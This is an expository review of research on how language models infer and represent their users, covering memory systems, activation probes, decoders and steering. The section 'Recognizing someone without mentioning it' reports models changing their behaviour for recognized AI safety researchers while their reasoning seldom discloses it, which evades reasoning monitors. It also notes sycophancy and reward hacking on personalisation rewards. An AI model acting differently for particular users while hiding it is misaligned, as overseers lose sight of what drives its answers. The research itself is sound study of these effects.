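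Later work also suggests that demographics add little once someone's values are known. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), models simulated people from 12 countries using written accounts of their values. Removing the demographics lowered average accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The task was probably easy because the accounts describe fairly directly the values that the questions are about. When the models inferred demographics from the accounts, their accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom, and country was the easiest attribute to recover. This is some evidence against the suggestion that remembered values pushed GPT-5.1 towards group averages by revealing people's demographics.

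### How few answers are enough

Users are unlikely to give a chatbot 200 statements about their values before asking for advice. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studied how well a language model can predict a person's other answers from only a few, using 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers trained an *encoder*, a separate network that turns whatever answers a person has given into 32 numbers and an estimate of how uncertain those numbers are. Another network turns the numbers into a steering direction for Llama 3 8B, which then answers further questions as that person might.

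The system also uses its uncertainty to choose questions. It estimates how much each remaining question would reveal about the answers it has to predict, asks the most informative one, and stops when it expects none of them to reveal much. After one of the 131 questions, it had achieved 43.5% of the improvement that the full questionnaire would have brought, and after two, 70.1%. It stopped after about eight questions on average, with 93.5% of the improvement. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, had achieved at most 42.2% when it stopped.

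These percentages are shares of what this system can learn from a full questionnaire, which is less than everything there is to know about a person. Much of what it learns is a person's position on a single scale, with religious and traditional people who oppose immigration at one end. The steered model's placement of new people on this scale correlated at 0.73 with their actual positions. A position on the scale is far more specific to a person than an age band, though many people share the same position.

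Xu and colleagues also compared predictions made from a person's own answers with predictions made from someone else's, a comparison missing from the GPT-4o results. On this survey, the encoder predicted people's answers 8.7 points more accurately when it had their own. Unsteered Llama, with all of a person's answers in its prompt, benefited from having the right person's answers about as much as the steered version did. So an ordinary model can make some use of individuating information in its prompt. But the experiment with eight questions doesn't show that a chatbot would do as well by itself, because the encoder chose the questions and made the inferences.

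On a second survey, steering improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions where the person agreed with the majority.

Putting someone's beliefs in the prompt can also produce a caricature of that person. Xu and colleagues gave Llama people's general beliefs about the world and had it write short opinions on their behalf. Whatever the question, 77.6% of the texts recited those beliefs, compared with 0.9% of the texts from the steered version. A user who once told a chatbot that everything happens for a reason might not want that belief repeated in an answer about vaccines.

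### When the label or the user changes

None of these experiments swapped a group label while the evidence grew. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) did so with six models, but the models judged students in short case descriptions, not users. When the description was vague, adding a label such as "low-income" changed the ratings by an average of 0.19 on scales from 1 to 4. When the description gave concrete figures such as grades and attendance, the average change was only 0.07.

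The label effect therefore shrank as the evidence became more diagnostic, as expected if inference is individuated, but in some cases the evidence reversed the effect without reducing its size. For example, when a description contained only vague praise, the models were more likely to attribute an immigrant student's results to a lack of effort than those of a student with no label, but they were less likely to do so when it contained average grades.

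A model may also have to revise its inferences about the user because a different person has started typing. An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested this with 96 artificial conversations. In 48 of them the new user announced the change, as when a mother took over after her son had gone to bed, and in the other 48 nobody mentioned it. After an announcement, a linear probe for age indicated the new user's age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the probe took up to two turns on average, depending on the age group.

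In many of these conversations the topic changed along with the user, from a teddy bear to a memo about project deadlines, so the probe may have responded to the topic rather than to the user. The experiment also stopped counting at the probe's first correct answer and didn't test whether the model's advice changed. Quick revision isn't always desirable, either. If Walter asks about dinosaurs on behalf of his grandson, a model that relies on the latest message might start explaining things to him as if he were six.

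### What a memory keeps

Many conversations are too short for much evidence to build up, so the information a chatbot has about a returning user depends on what it has stored. *MemMachine* (2026) describes a system that keeps the raw record of past conversations alongside a profile of general statements, for example that the user works in financial services or prefers vegetarian restaurants.

*QUMem* (2026) divides each episode into facts, preferences and principles behind the user's decisions. For a user who takes up swimming, it might store the fact that she joined a club, her preference for supportive classes, and the principle that she tends to choose low-pressure exercise. It also keeps the episode so a model can check the evidence.

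The principle is the most helpful of these for predicting something new, but also the most likely to be wrong. She may have joined the club because it is next to her office. A model that still has the episode could detect that the principle rests on a single decision, but if it has only the principle, it might advise her against entering a race she would enjoy.

A summary can also affect how a system interprets the episodes it summarizes. In *Bi-Mem* (2026), a model writes a detailed persona of the user from all the stored scenes. It then returns to each scene and adds any connection to the persona that the scene's summary missed, for instance that an outing fits one of the user's interests. This resembles further assessment in the continuum model, where Ines interpreted Walter's missed meetings in light of her latest impression of him. The persona could make later evidence look more consistent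 than it was, even though it describes one person and isn't a group stereotype.

How inferences change also depends on the rules for updating them. In a pilot experiment in *The Personalization Mirage*, models updated a structured memory over eight rounds, with instructions not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The researchers chose this rule to imitate real memory systems, which favour keeping entries, and acknowledge that it encourages entries to pile up. Under such a rule, a mistaken guess that a user is elderly could survive any number of remarks that make it unlikely but don't directly contradict it.

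### What could take the place of motivation

In the human experiments, people who shared a prize with someone paid closer attention to what that person was like. A language model has no prize to win, so the most plausible substitutes for that incentive are instructions, longer reasoning and training.

Instructing models to be fair has had mixed results. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed prejudiced remarks about social groups into 100 turns of ordinary tasks. Models with a long-term memory became more biased in their decisions about other people as the remarks accumulated. A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and not for long. Labelling each exchange for fairness before storing it cut the accumulation of bias by more than half. The instruction mentioned earlier, not to favour any group, worked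 only for some kinds of advice.

The experiments on outcome dependency suggest how to test the effect of asking a model to be accurate about a person, which is different from asking it to be fair to groups. Researchers could tell a model that it is important to judge this user accurately, once when it has only a label and once when it also has diagnostic statements. If the instruction works as the shared prize did in those experiments, it should reduce the label effect only when the model has the statements. If it reduces the effect in both cases, the model is probably just avoiding the label.

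Longer reasoning might be a counterpart to closer attention, but it doesn't reliably have the same effect. It didn't help in the flight task, at least with older models. In the counselling study, when the models were given concrete figures, DeepSeek Reasoner, which is built to reason before it answers, still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average than unlabelled ones, while the other models' differences approached zero. This is one model, and the study didn't vary how much the same model reasoned.

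In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion affects stereotyping in language models. Anger tends to make people's judgements more stereotypical, while sadness tends to make people examine the evidence more carefully. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, short cases with credible points on both sides and a cue to the person's group or role. They induced the emotions through the prompt or by steering. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how closely the model's judgements followed the stereotype.

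Emotion did affect the model's other decisions. It almost never gambled after a prompt that induced fear, and it gambled more after one that induced anger, even when the odds were against it. Tak and colleagues suggest that stereotyping stayed the same because the model reasoned explicitly in every condition, so emotion could do little to change how carefully it processed the evidence. Repeating the test without written reasoning would help check this. The analogy with people is loose because a model given an emotional prompt often reasons calmly about what the emotion implies. In one example, it declines to gamble because it infers that the user wants it to show fear.

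The length of a model's reasoning could be a measure of how much attention it gives to facts that contradict its expectations. Erber and Fiske found that people with something at stake paid more attention to such facts. Researchers could tell a model that a user has repaired a web page, giving his age as 75 in one version and 25 in the other, and compare how much it writes about the repair. They would also have to read the reasoning, because a model might use the extra words to explain the repair away or to decide that the older man must be a retired engineer.

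Training has produced the clearest improvement so far. After Bayesian teaching, models learned more from each choice a user made, and Qiu and colleagues got similar results by training models to prefer better answers over worse ones. Rewards for personalisation need care, however. A model could earn a reward for seeming personal by reciting the user's beliefs, and could earn much of a reward for average accuracy by predicting the group centroid. A reward for predicting how a user differs from others with the same demographics would be harder to earn without individuating information.

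Even so, training differs from a human motive because it happens before the model encounters any users and changes how it treats users in general. Only something in the context, such as an instruction or the user's own request, can make the model treat one user with more care than another. Ines, by contrast, became attentive to Walter when she learned that her mark depended on him, and she could have remained indifferent to everyone else on the course.

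A person who isn't paying attention may never take in what Walter says, whereas a model processes every word in its context and is more likely to lack information that nobody has retrieved from memory or asked for. The question selection in *VISTA* addresses that shortage, much as motivated perceivers ask for more information about someone. But the system asks whenever it estimates that an answer would improve its predictions enough, whether or not misjudging this person would matter.

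## Reading a model's picture of its user from its activations

A chatbot's answers don't always show what it has inferred about a user. In the flight experiments, Gemma 2 9B's activations contained information about the user's preferences that the model didn't fully use in its recommendations. Researchers can try to read such inferences from the activations, but they have to make sure they aren't just detecting the words of the conversation, and check whether the model uses what they find.

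### The first probes

A 2024 study by Chen and colleagues established the approach for this work. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, generating 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They then trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. *Reading probes* used the activations at the end of a sentence about the user that the researchers added to the conversation. *Control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's own message and supplied the directions for steering the model.

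The reading probes identified the attribute in 94% to 98% of conversations, and the control probes in 91% to 96%. These high scores don't necessarily mean that Llama had inferred who its user was.

### How much the wording gives away

The simpler explanation for the miso soup conversations also applies here. A role-played teenager will probably mention homework, and a probe could learn to associate that word with the label "teenager" even if Llama had inferred nothing about the user's age.

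In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg measured how far this explanation goes. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The classifier's accuracy is the *floor*, which anyone can reach without looking inside a language model. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that the full conversation allows, and the *headroom* is the gap between floor and ceiling. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

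$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For gender, the reading probe was right 94% of the time and the text classifier 92%. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg set it to 100%. This gives

$$U = \frac{94 - 92}{100 - 92} = 0.25,$$

or 0.27 with unrounded figures. A quarter of the headroom may sound respectable, but there was hardly any headroom to recover. Garg's test sets contained roughly 580 to 900 conversations, so two percentage points come to between 12 and 18 of them. The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 94%, which includes the probe's score. The result also depends heavily on the ceiling. If a perfect reader could identify the gender in only 96% of the conversations, the same probe would have recovered half the headroom.

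The other attributes look much the same. The last column shows how well the text classifier did when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's role-play and tested it on Llama's.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier | Text classifier, GPT-3.5 to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

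No reading probe clearly beat the text classifier, and every control probe scored below it. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the role-played user wrote. Some of these clues came from the way GPT-3.5 plays its characters, since the classifier lost accuracy on characters played by Llama.

Garg concludes from this only that the published accuracies can't establish whether Llama has a user model. The characters revealed their attributes by design, so a probe would score well whether Llama had inferred the attribute or merely registered the words. To settle the question, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

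All the information about a user still has to come from the text, but interpreting some of it takes knowledge. Suppose a user says she was ten when she watched the first moon landing. A language model that has learned the date of the landing can infer that she is in her late sixties, but a text classifier can't use this clue if the landing never came up in its training conversations.

Probes for other properties have passed tests of this kind. *How High Is 0.6?* also re-examines probes that researchers trained to tell true comparisons of numbers from false ones. Those probes then recognized correct Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while a text classifier with the same training was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Researchers could run a similar test for users by training a gender probe on GPT-3.5's conversations and trying it on Llama's, where it would have to be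 right more than 76% of the time.

Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses what a probe reads, so the steering results are separate evidence. Pushing Llama's activations towards "low socioeconomic status" changed its answer about flights to Hawaii, even though the control probes had scored below the floor. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how attributes in the input change a model's activations and how those changes affect its output. They report a causal effect in all the open-weight chatbots they tested. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found similar directions in four open models for attributes inferred from names and occupations.

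Steering results are also ambiguous, because a direction learned from role-played poor users could encode their typical topics and vocabulary as well as their poverty. The Hawaii answer is easier to explain as an inference about the user than as a change of topic, but a single answer can't rule out the latter.

### Comparing the readout with the model's own guess

Chen and colleagues trained their 2024 probes on the attribute each character was supposed to have, but a model can be wrong about its user. Gemma inferred that the clothing designer was a woman, so a probe that perfectly predicted his true gender would not have revealed Gemma's mistake.

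*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research lab Transluce, compares readouts from a model's activations with the model's revealed belief about the user. To find the revealed belief, the researchers add a follow-up request to the conversation, sample several replies, and have another language model judge what the replies assume about the user.

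Choi and colleagues trained a *decoder* instead of a probe. A decoder is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The method comes from *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives the recorded activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

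The training examples covered 80 attributes. In one, the system prompt describes a user who exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the reply fitted the attribute better than a reply generated without the system prompt, and fitted it well enough on its own. This left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so it couldn't copy the answer from the system prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers left six attributes, including gender, out of training to test whether the decoder could read attributes it hadn't been trained on.

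Choi and colleagues require a readout to pass two tests. The *consistency* test checks whether the readout matches the model's revealed belief. The *control* test checks whether editing the activations to change the readout also changes the model's behaviour. A readout that only correlates with whatever drives the behaviour could still pass the consistency test.

The researchers tested consistency on real conversations from PRISM, where users seldom state the attributes directly. Suitable follow-up requests were hard to find because a request can itself influence the answer. For example, when Llama was asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Only two requests worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for an obituary, and only for gender with the 8B model. The researchers kept the conversations for which both requests gave the same gender,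 whether or not it was correct.

The decoder named the user's true gender 61% of the time, while Llama named it 56% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users did. The decoder therefore seems to read Llama's guess about the user's gender, including when that guess is wrong, better than the user's actual gender.

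The 73% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Llama's revealed belief was "male". If it was "male" in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always output "male" would do nearly as well. A text classifier trained to predict the revealed belief would give the kind of floor Garg recommends. The headroom may be small here too, but for the opposite reason. Real conversations often contain little information about the user's gender, which limits how well any method can predict it.

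With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, asking directly worked much worse. The model gave the true gender 26% of the time when it could answer freely and 6% when it had to choose from a list. Its decoder was right 47% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve. But 47% is no better than one would expect from always guessing the most common gender, so the gap doesn't show that the decoder had found a hidden inference.

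Another of their test sets used first-person descriptions that language models had written to fit stereotypes. In one, the user often feels anxious when shopping for clothes in person, and the intended answer is "female". For the 8B model, the researchers kept the 2,666 of 4,000 descriptions for which Llama's infobox gave the intended answer. A decoder that does well on these is reading which group Llama assigns the user to, not what Llama then infers from the group.

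### When reading works and control doesn't

To test whether the activations control what Llama writes, the researchers adjusted them in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for instance from Switzerland to Lebanon. They then put the edited activations back into Llama and read its output.

A decoder that reads a single middle layer and one that reads every layer were about equally good at reading the user's attributes, but only the second could reliably change Llama's behaviour. With the single-layer decoder, the readout switched to the new attribute, but Llama's replies changed much less. A decoder trained on the more general examples from *LatentQA* read the stereotyped descriptions almost perfectly but did much worse at control. An accurate readout can therefore come from activations that have little effect on the answer.

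Choi and colleagues also looked for individual units in Llama's network, called neurons, that strongly affected which country it assigned to a user. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the "France" neurons, Llama became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answer shifted with it. The decoder had never seen edits of this kind in training, so the result is fairly good evidence that it reads something Llama uses. The single-layer decoder did just as well, which suggests that it failed at control because of how the researchers used it to edit activations, not because it read them poorly.

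Transluce's later paper *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach by training such assistants directly to predict a model's behaviour.

### A name that changes nothing

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared two cues to gender in 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles, one using features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other avoiding them. In a second experiment, they also told the model to sign off with one of the ten most common men's or women's names in the 1990 US census.

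Requests with the stylistic features more common among women generally got replies that were easier to read, with shorter words and less formal language. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity. Yet linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B could identify both cues, the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the gender of the name but that this information doesn't influence the text.

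Their evidence for this is incomplete, because the replies in the name experiment seem to have come from GPT-4, while the probes read a much smaller model. The probe's accuracy of 71.7% is also well below what a text classifier could reach, since with only 20 names it could learn which ones belong to women and be right nearly every time. The probe averaged the activations over the whole request, in which a name takes up only a token or two, and this may have hidden most of the information.

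A text classifier could probably recognize the style just as easily, because GPT-4 had added words like "maybe" to one version and removed them from the other. The 98.8% therefore shows that Llama registers the style, but doesn't show that it infers the user's gender from it.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender and then produce stereotyped text. If so, a woman's name should have a similar effect to a woman's style, unless the model treats the name as a much weaker cue, which it might, since people also ask for letters on someone else's behalf. The name had no effect, which makes it more likely that the model is responding directly to the wording of the request. In one example, the rewritten request begins "Let's compose an email together", and the model replies with chat before the email, whereas it answers the plainer request with the email straight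 away. Simple imitation doesn't explain everything, because the complexity of the requests accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. But a model can respond to an invitation to work together without imitating its style or guessing the user's gender.

### What a model assumes the user wants

Models answer questions about what a user wants more readily than questions about the user's race or gender. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) used this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* to study why chatbots tell people what they want to hear. They had models read a message and rate, from 0 to 1, how much the user was seeking validation, objectivity, information, emotional support and so on.

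Many of the messages came from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose posters who had been in the wrong. One had told a coworker that it was unhealthy to be fat. Llama 3.3 70B's scores for this poster were 0.6 for seeking validation and 0.8 for seeking objectivity, and its explanation was that the poster had asked for a judgement. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in more than a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's open-ended descriptions of posters from this forum.

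To test whether such statements correspond to anything inside a model, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the ratings from Llama's activations. The probes could tell high ratings from low ones fairly well within each dataset, so they weren't just distinguishing personal dilemmas from trivia questions. Probes trained only on requests for personal advice did almost as well on the other datasets.

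However, some of these probes predicted Gemini's or GPT-4o's ratings from Llama's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama's ratings worked better than its own. The probes may therefore read features of the message that any competent reader would notice, rather than an assumption made by the model under study.

Steering gives better evidence that these features affect the model's replies. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "seeking validation" and related assumptions, the replies became more validating, and pushing the other way made them less so. Pushing towards "seeking objectivity" unexpectedly made the replies more vague and hedged, so a direction's effect can evidently differ from what its label suggests. The effects on factual questions were small.

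Asking a model to state its assumptions can also change what it does next. In some cases, the model's replies became more sycophantic after it rated the user, so the ratings aren't a neutral record of what it would have assumed without being asked. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the assumptions are beliefs.

They suspect that the assumptions come from training on conversations between people. Participants read messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. They chose reassurance or empathy as the support wanted 94% of the time when they took the message as addressed to another person, and 58% of the time when they imagined putting the question to an AI system. The models' average ratings for "seeking validation" were above 0.72, closer to what people expect of one another.

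A model that assumes everyone who asks "Am I in the wrong?" wants comfort is treating the user as a type, even though no demographic group is involved. To test for this, researchers could add diagnostic evidence, such as an earlier message in which the user complains about flattery. If the inference is individuated, the rating for validation should fall and the replies should become franker.

### Recognizing someone without mentioning it

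Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found in *User awareness in frontier models* that a model's written reasoning can leave out an inference about the user that affects its answer. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which puts the user's account email address in the model's context, and added a note with the user's name and profession.

The experiment used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then state how confident it was that it would really act that way.

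Its confidence averaged 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. The invented colleagues also lowered it, but by less. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the employer, which is a category cue, from the effect of recognizing a particular person. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5.0 points, far outside the range for ordinary users.

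What a model has learned about a real person can be individuating information, but the model may also use the name only to pick a narrow type, such as "AI safety researcher". Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities and accounted for eight of the ten largest overall shifts, which fits the second explanation. However, the shifts also differed from person to person. On borderline requests, Claude treated Askell as suspicious 7.3 points less often than ordinary users, but the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. In a repeat of the experiment with GLM-5.2, the largest shift was for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, while Askell ranked only 45th. The models therefore don't use the same information for everyone in the field, or the same information as each other.

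Another model checked summaries of Claude's reasoning from 14,066 trials and found an explicit reference to who the user was in only 118 of them (0.84%). The full reasoning, which wasn't available, may have contained more. But the difference in behaviour didn't depend entirely on written reasoning, since Claude's confidence showed a similar pattern when it answered without it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users and invented Anthropic employees on 24 models. Her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of the models, significantly in 16. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning from the older GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, but in under 3% from the latest GPT and Claude models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%. The shifts in behaviour did not decline comparably in the newer models.

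The researchers also tried stating that the user worked in AI alignment, without naming them. This changed the models' behaviour too, but the models mentioned the group in their reasoning much more often than they mentioned recognizing a person, and the effect shrank much more when they answered without reasoning. The effect of a stated group therefore seems to depend largely on the written reasoning, while the effect of recognizing a person mostly does not. Someone who monitored only that reasoning would be more likely to notice a model using the group than recognizing the user.

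## Internal signs of a type and of an individual

If a probe detects "old" in a chatbot's activations while Walter types, the chatbot may be inferring everything else about him from "old", or it may be treating his age as one fact alongside the repaired page and the birdsong recordings. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to change the activations and see which inferences change.

### What to look for

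If a model treats a user mainly as a member of a category, cues with little in common should push its activations in the same direction, which we can call the *group direction*. A stated age, a mention of retirement and an old-fashioned first name would all push towards "old". The model's other inferences should depend on this direction. If an experimenter moves the activations from "old" to "young" without changing the text, the chatbot should simultaneously explain less about software, stop suggesting that Walter phone his bank and recommend riskier investments.

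An individuated model could also have a direction for age, since it may track age as one of the user's attributes. But its other inferences should depend mainly on what Walter has said. The experimenter could change its estimate of his computer skills without changing its estimate of his caution with money. If she blocked later tokens from attending to the sentence about the repaired page, only the estimates that depend on that sentence should change. Removing the group direction should leave most of the model's estimates about him unchanged.

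A model that had recategorized Walter as a retired engineer would pass some of these tests. Removing "old" would change little, because the model's estimates of his computer and maths skills would both depend on "engineer". The experimenter therefore has to look for new types as well as the obvious one.

### A mediation experiment

*Mediation* means that one thing affects another through a third. A cue to Walter's age might affect the chatbot's advice through the group direction, or directly. The experiment proposed below would test this. Published studies have carried out only parts of it.

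1. Write matched conversations in which the user is 75 or 25, with several different cues to each age. In half of them, the user also describes four web pages he has repaired. End each conversation with requests unrelated to the cues.
2. Use some of the cues to find the group direction $v$, scaled to a length of 1. Check that it also separates old from young users when the conversation contains only the other cues, and that it does so better than a text classifier.
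3. Run the model on a conversation with a 75-year-old, but change the position of its activations along $v$ to the average position for 25-year-olds, $g_{25}$:

$$h' = h + (g_{25} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

4. Repeat this edit at every token from the cue onwards and in all later layers. Otherwise, the model could work out the user's age again from the text.
5. Score what the replies imply about several traits, including some that the repairs have nothing to do with.

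The table gives invented results for one trait, computer skill, scored from 0 to 100. As in the earlier example, old people average 40, young people average 60, and this user's four repairs suggest a score of 70. The first three columns of numbers are for conversations that mention the repairs.

| How the model judges | User is 75 | User is 25 | User is 75, activations edited to 25 | User is 75, no repairs mentioned |
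|---|---|---|---|---|
| By category alone | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| With ideal weights | 55 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
| By the person, ignoring groups | 62 | 62 | 62 | 50 |
| By a new type, "engineer" | 70 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| By surface cues | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Let $T$ be the estimate of the user's skill. The share of the label effect that passes through the group direction is

$$\text{mediated share} = \frac{T_{75,\text{ edited}} - T_{75}}{T_{25} - T_{75}}.$$

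The share is 1 for the model that judges by category and for the ideal judge, who also infers from the group but gives it less weight. It is 0 for the model that responds to surface cues. A high share therefore indicates category-based judgement only if the label effect is also larger than the evidence justifies. The share is undefined for the two models whose label effect is zero, because calculating it means dividing by that effect. To distinguish those two, the experimenter would check whether the repairs also raised the estimate of the user's maths, and whether a push against "engineer" lowered both estimates.

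Real results would probably be mixed. If changing the text raised the estimate by 12 points and editing the activations raised it by 9, the mediated share would be 0.75. The other 3 points could come from a response to surface cues or from information about age that $v$ missed.

The experiment needs several controls. A random direction of the same size shows how much any disturbance changes the answers, and a direction for another attribute, such as gender, shows whether the effect is specific to age. Another control is a conversation in which a 25-year-old talks about his 75-year-old grandfather. If the model's activations lie as far towards "old" in this conversation as in Walter's, the direction tracks talk of old age rather than the user's age.

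A failed edit can also look like a negative result. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent who did what to whom, drew no conclusion from an edit unless it changed the model's answers by a minimum amount and by more than the strongest control did. It also separated clean negatives from effects that were statistically significant but no larger than those of the controls. In the age experiment, the edit should at least change the user's age in a story the model writes about him. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything from an unchanged estimate of his computer skills.

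### Which layers carry a cue to the answer

The closest work so far is the study by Yan and colleagues of conversations with and without cues to the user's group. They looked for the layers through which these cues change film recommendations, using *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the neutral conversation but replaced one layer's activations at the last token with those from the conversation with cues. Leaving out a small constant that they add for stability, the share of the cues' effect that the layer reproduces is

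$$1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}{D(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{cued}})},$$

where each $p$ is the model's set of probabilities for the next token and $D$ measures how different two such sets are.

In the ten layers with the highest shares, the size of the difference between cued and neutral activations correlated with how much the recommendations changed. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3 8B for cues that the user was Asian. Cues that the user was white had no significant effect, and their correlation was at most 0.34.

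These layers may represent only the choice of film, not the user. At the last token, the model is about to write a film title, so patching could have carried over that choice. When Yan and colleagues inspected conversations with large effects, over 90% of the difference in probabilities came from 20 tokens, mostly the beginnings of titles associated with the group. They don't claim that the model infers the user's identity before it chooses a film.

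Experiments on combined cues give some evidence about whether different cues to a group move a model's activations in the same direction. For each conversation with cues to two groups, such as race and gender, researchers tried to reconstruct the change in activations from the changes that each set of cues produced alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit averaged 0.646 with both changes and 0.443 with only one. It fell to 0.095 when they used the two changes from another conversation with cues to the same groups. If all cues to a group moved the activations mainly in one shared direction, this last fit should have been much higher. Most of what a cue adds therefore seems to be specific to that cue or conversation.

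A direction averaged over many conversations still affected the recommendations, so the cues do have something in common. In Mistral 7B, pushing against the average gender direction lowered the share of films associated with a gender by 16.9 percentage points and changed the share associated with a race by only 0.4 points. The effects were less separate in Qwen3 8B, where in one case the shares of films associated with race and with age fell together, by 13.0 and 10.4 points. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model and target, and in three of those seven the other group's content stayed the same.

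Some of these edits did more than remove a direction. Yan and colleagues replaced $h$ with $h - \alpha (v \cdot h)v$, which removes the direction when $\alpha = 1$. At their strongest setting, $\alpha = 5$, the edit reverses the activations' component along $v$ and makes it four times as large. Such an edit can show that a direction affects the output, but it can't show what a model would infer about someone if it had no information about their group. The study also measured only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether other inferences about the user changed too.

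### A user in 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers many inferences at once. Its method, *belief self-distillation*, compresses a model's answers about a user into a short list of numbers that researchers can read and edit.

The researchers began by asking Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions about the users in a large set of conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes. Five were demographic or political, such as gender and income, and the others included the user's intent, mood and trust in AI. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the model's probabilities for each answer. The result, $b_a(c)$, is the model's belief about attribute $a$ of the user in conversation $c$, whether or not it is true.

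They then used two copies of the same model. The "teacher" reads the conversation, while the "student" sees only a question about the user. A matrix $A$ compresses the teacher's activations at the last token into a *user vector*, and a matrix $B$ adds this vector to the student's activations:

$$v_{\text{user}} = A h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B v_{\text{user}}.$$

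The teacher's activations contain 4,096 numbers and the user vector only 128. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(b_a(c) \,\big\|\, \hat{b}_a(c)\big) \right],$$

where $\hat{b}_a(c)$ is the student's answer and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far it is from the original one. The student never sees the conversation, so it can answer correctly only if the 128 numbers contain what it needs.

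Linear probes on the user vector recovered Llama's answers with an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors. This F1 score is a measure of accuracy that counts rare answers as much as common ones.

To edit a belief, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average vector for users whom the model had placed in one class, such as "male", from the average for another class, such as "female". Adding this difference through $B$ changed Llama's answer about the target attribute 78% of the time. Similar edits to the full activations changed it 21% of the time, and random edits 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other models: 44% versus 21% for OLMo and 51% versus 38% for Qwen. In Llama, the edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes an average of 37% of the time.

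### Types in the model or types in the method?

The 37% looks like a sign of category-based impression formation, where changing one belief changes the others, but it could also result from how the researchers built their edits. Users whom Llama takes for university graduates probably differ in assumed income from those it takes for school leavers. The difference between the two groups' average vectors would then contain income as well as education, even if Llama never infers one from the other. The attributes may also be correlated in reality, in which case an ideal judge who learned of someone's degree would also revise her estimate of their income.

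Researchers could check this by building the edit from averages over users who differ in education but for whom the model gives the same answers about income. If that edit still changed the answer about income, in the direction of the stereotype and by more than the real link between education and income justifies, that would be much better evidence of a type. The 37% figure doesn't measure direction, because the other attributes had no target value, so a change in any direction presumably counted.

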